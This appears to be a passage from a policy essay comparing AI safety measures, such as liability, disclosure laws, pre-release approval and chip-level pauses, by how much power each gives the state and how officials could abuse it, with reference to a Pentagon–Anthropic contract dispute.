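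Davidson and colleagues describe a fear that leaders will replace people who can refuse orders with machines that can't, but this fear has weaker support. The Pentagon did want a system without the supplier's restrictions, but armies have never let a missile's maker choose its targets, and wanting control over a weapon is very different from planning a coup. Still, a ban on mass surveillance in a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for one in law, because a later chief executive could give it up.

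Petti's fear of an unaccountable monopoly fits the case worst. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and said the agreement included similar limits. Having several suppliers protects the country against a plot by one company, but it also makes companies' consciences a weaker safeguard, because a government can more easily find a supplier that will agree to an improper request. If the government can choose among four suppliers and each independently has an even chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is only about 6%.

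The dispute should also worry people who want a federal agency to approve frontier models. An administration willing to blacklist Anthropic over a contract might also have been willing to delay the release of the company's next model. Amodei proposed such an agency in June, four months after the administration blacklisted his company.

### How much power each measure gives the state

Safety measures aimed at the same danger can affect liberty very differently, because officials can misuse whatever powers each measure gives them. The table starts with the measure that gives the state the least power.

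| Measure | What it lets the state do | How officials could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on the state's own use of AI | Less than it can do now | Break the limits in secret |
| Voluntary pacing by companies | Nothing new, unless they need an antitrust waiver | Give waivers to friends |
| Liability for harm | Award damages through the courts | Very little |
| Disclosure laws | Demand reports and fine companies | Fine only companies they dislike |
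| A duty to take reasonable care | Sue before a disaster happens | Bring lawsuits for political reasons |
| Approval before release | Keep a model off the market | Withhold approval until the company obeys |
| A pause built into chips | Halt almost all large-scale AI | Threaten to halt it |
| A ban on advanced research | Inspect laboratories and restrict publication | Search and silence critics |
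| A single government project | Own the most powerful AI | Use it to stay in power |

Amodei's September proposals mostly belong in the second row. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called them "relatively toothless", which is a defect to someone who wants to restrain the companies but an advantage to someone who mainly fears the state. A libertarian who puts the risk at one in a billion has no reason to support measures stronger than liability, but one who accepts the figure of 1 in 1,000 has reason to consider forbidding a project. The table shows how to do that with the least state power.

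The wording of a law can also affect how much a safety measure threatens liberty. For example, Congress could let a company release its model unless an agency persuaded a judge within 30 days that it was too dangerous. The state could still stop a dangerous release, but an official couldn't delay a model indefinitely by failing to act. An expiry date would also help, because the power would lapse unless legislators voted to keep it.

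The last row applies whether or not safety advocates get their way. A government that expected AI to decide its contest with China might take over the laboratories to speed them up. Legal limits on how the state may use AI would therefore protect people under either side's policies, and they require the least compromise of libertarian principles.
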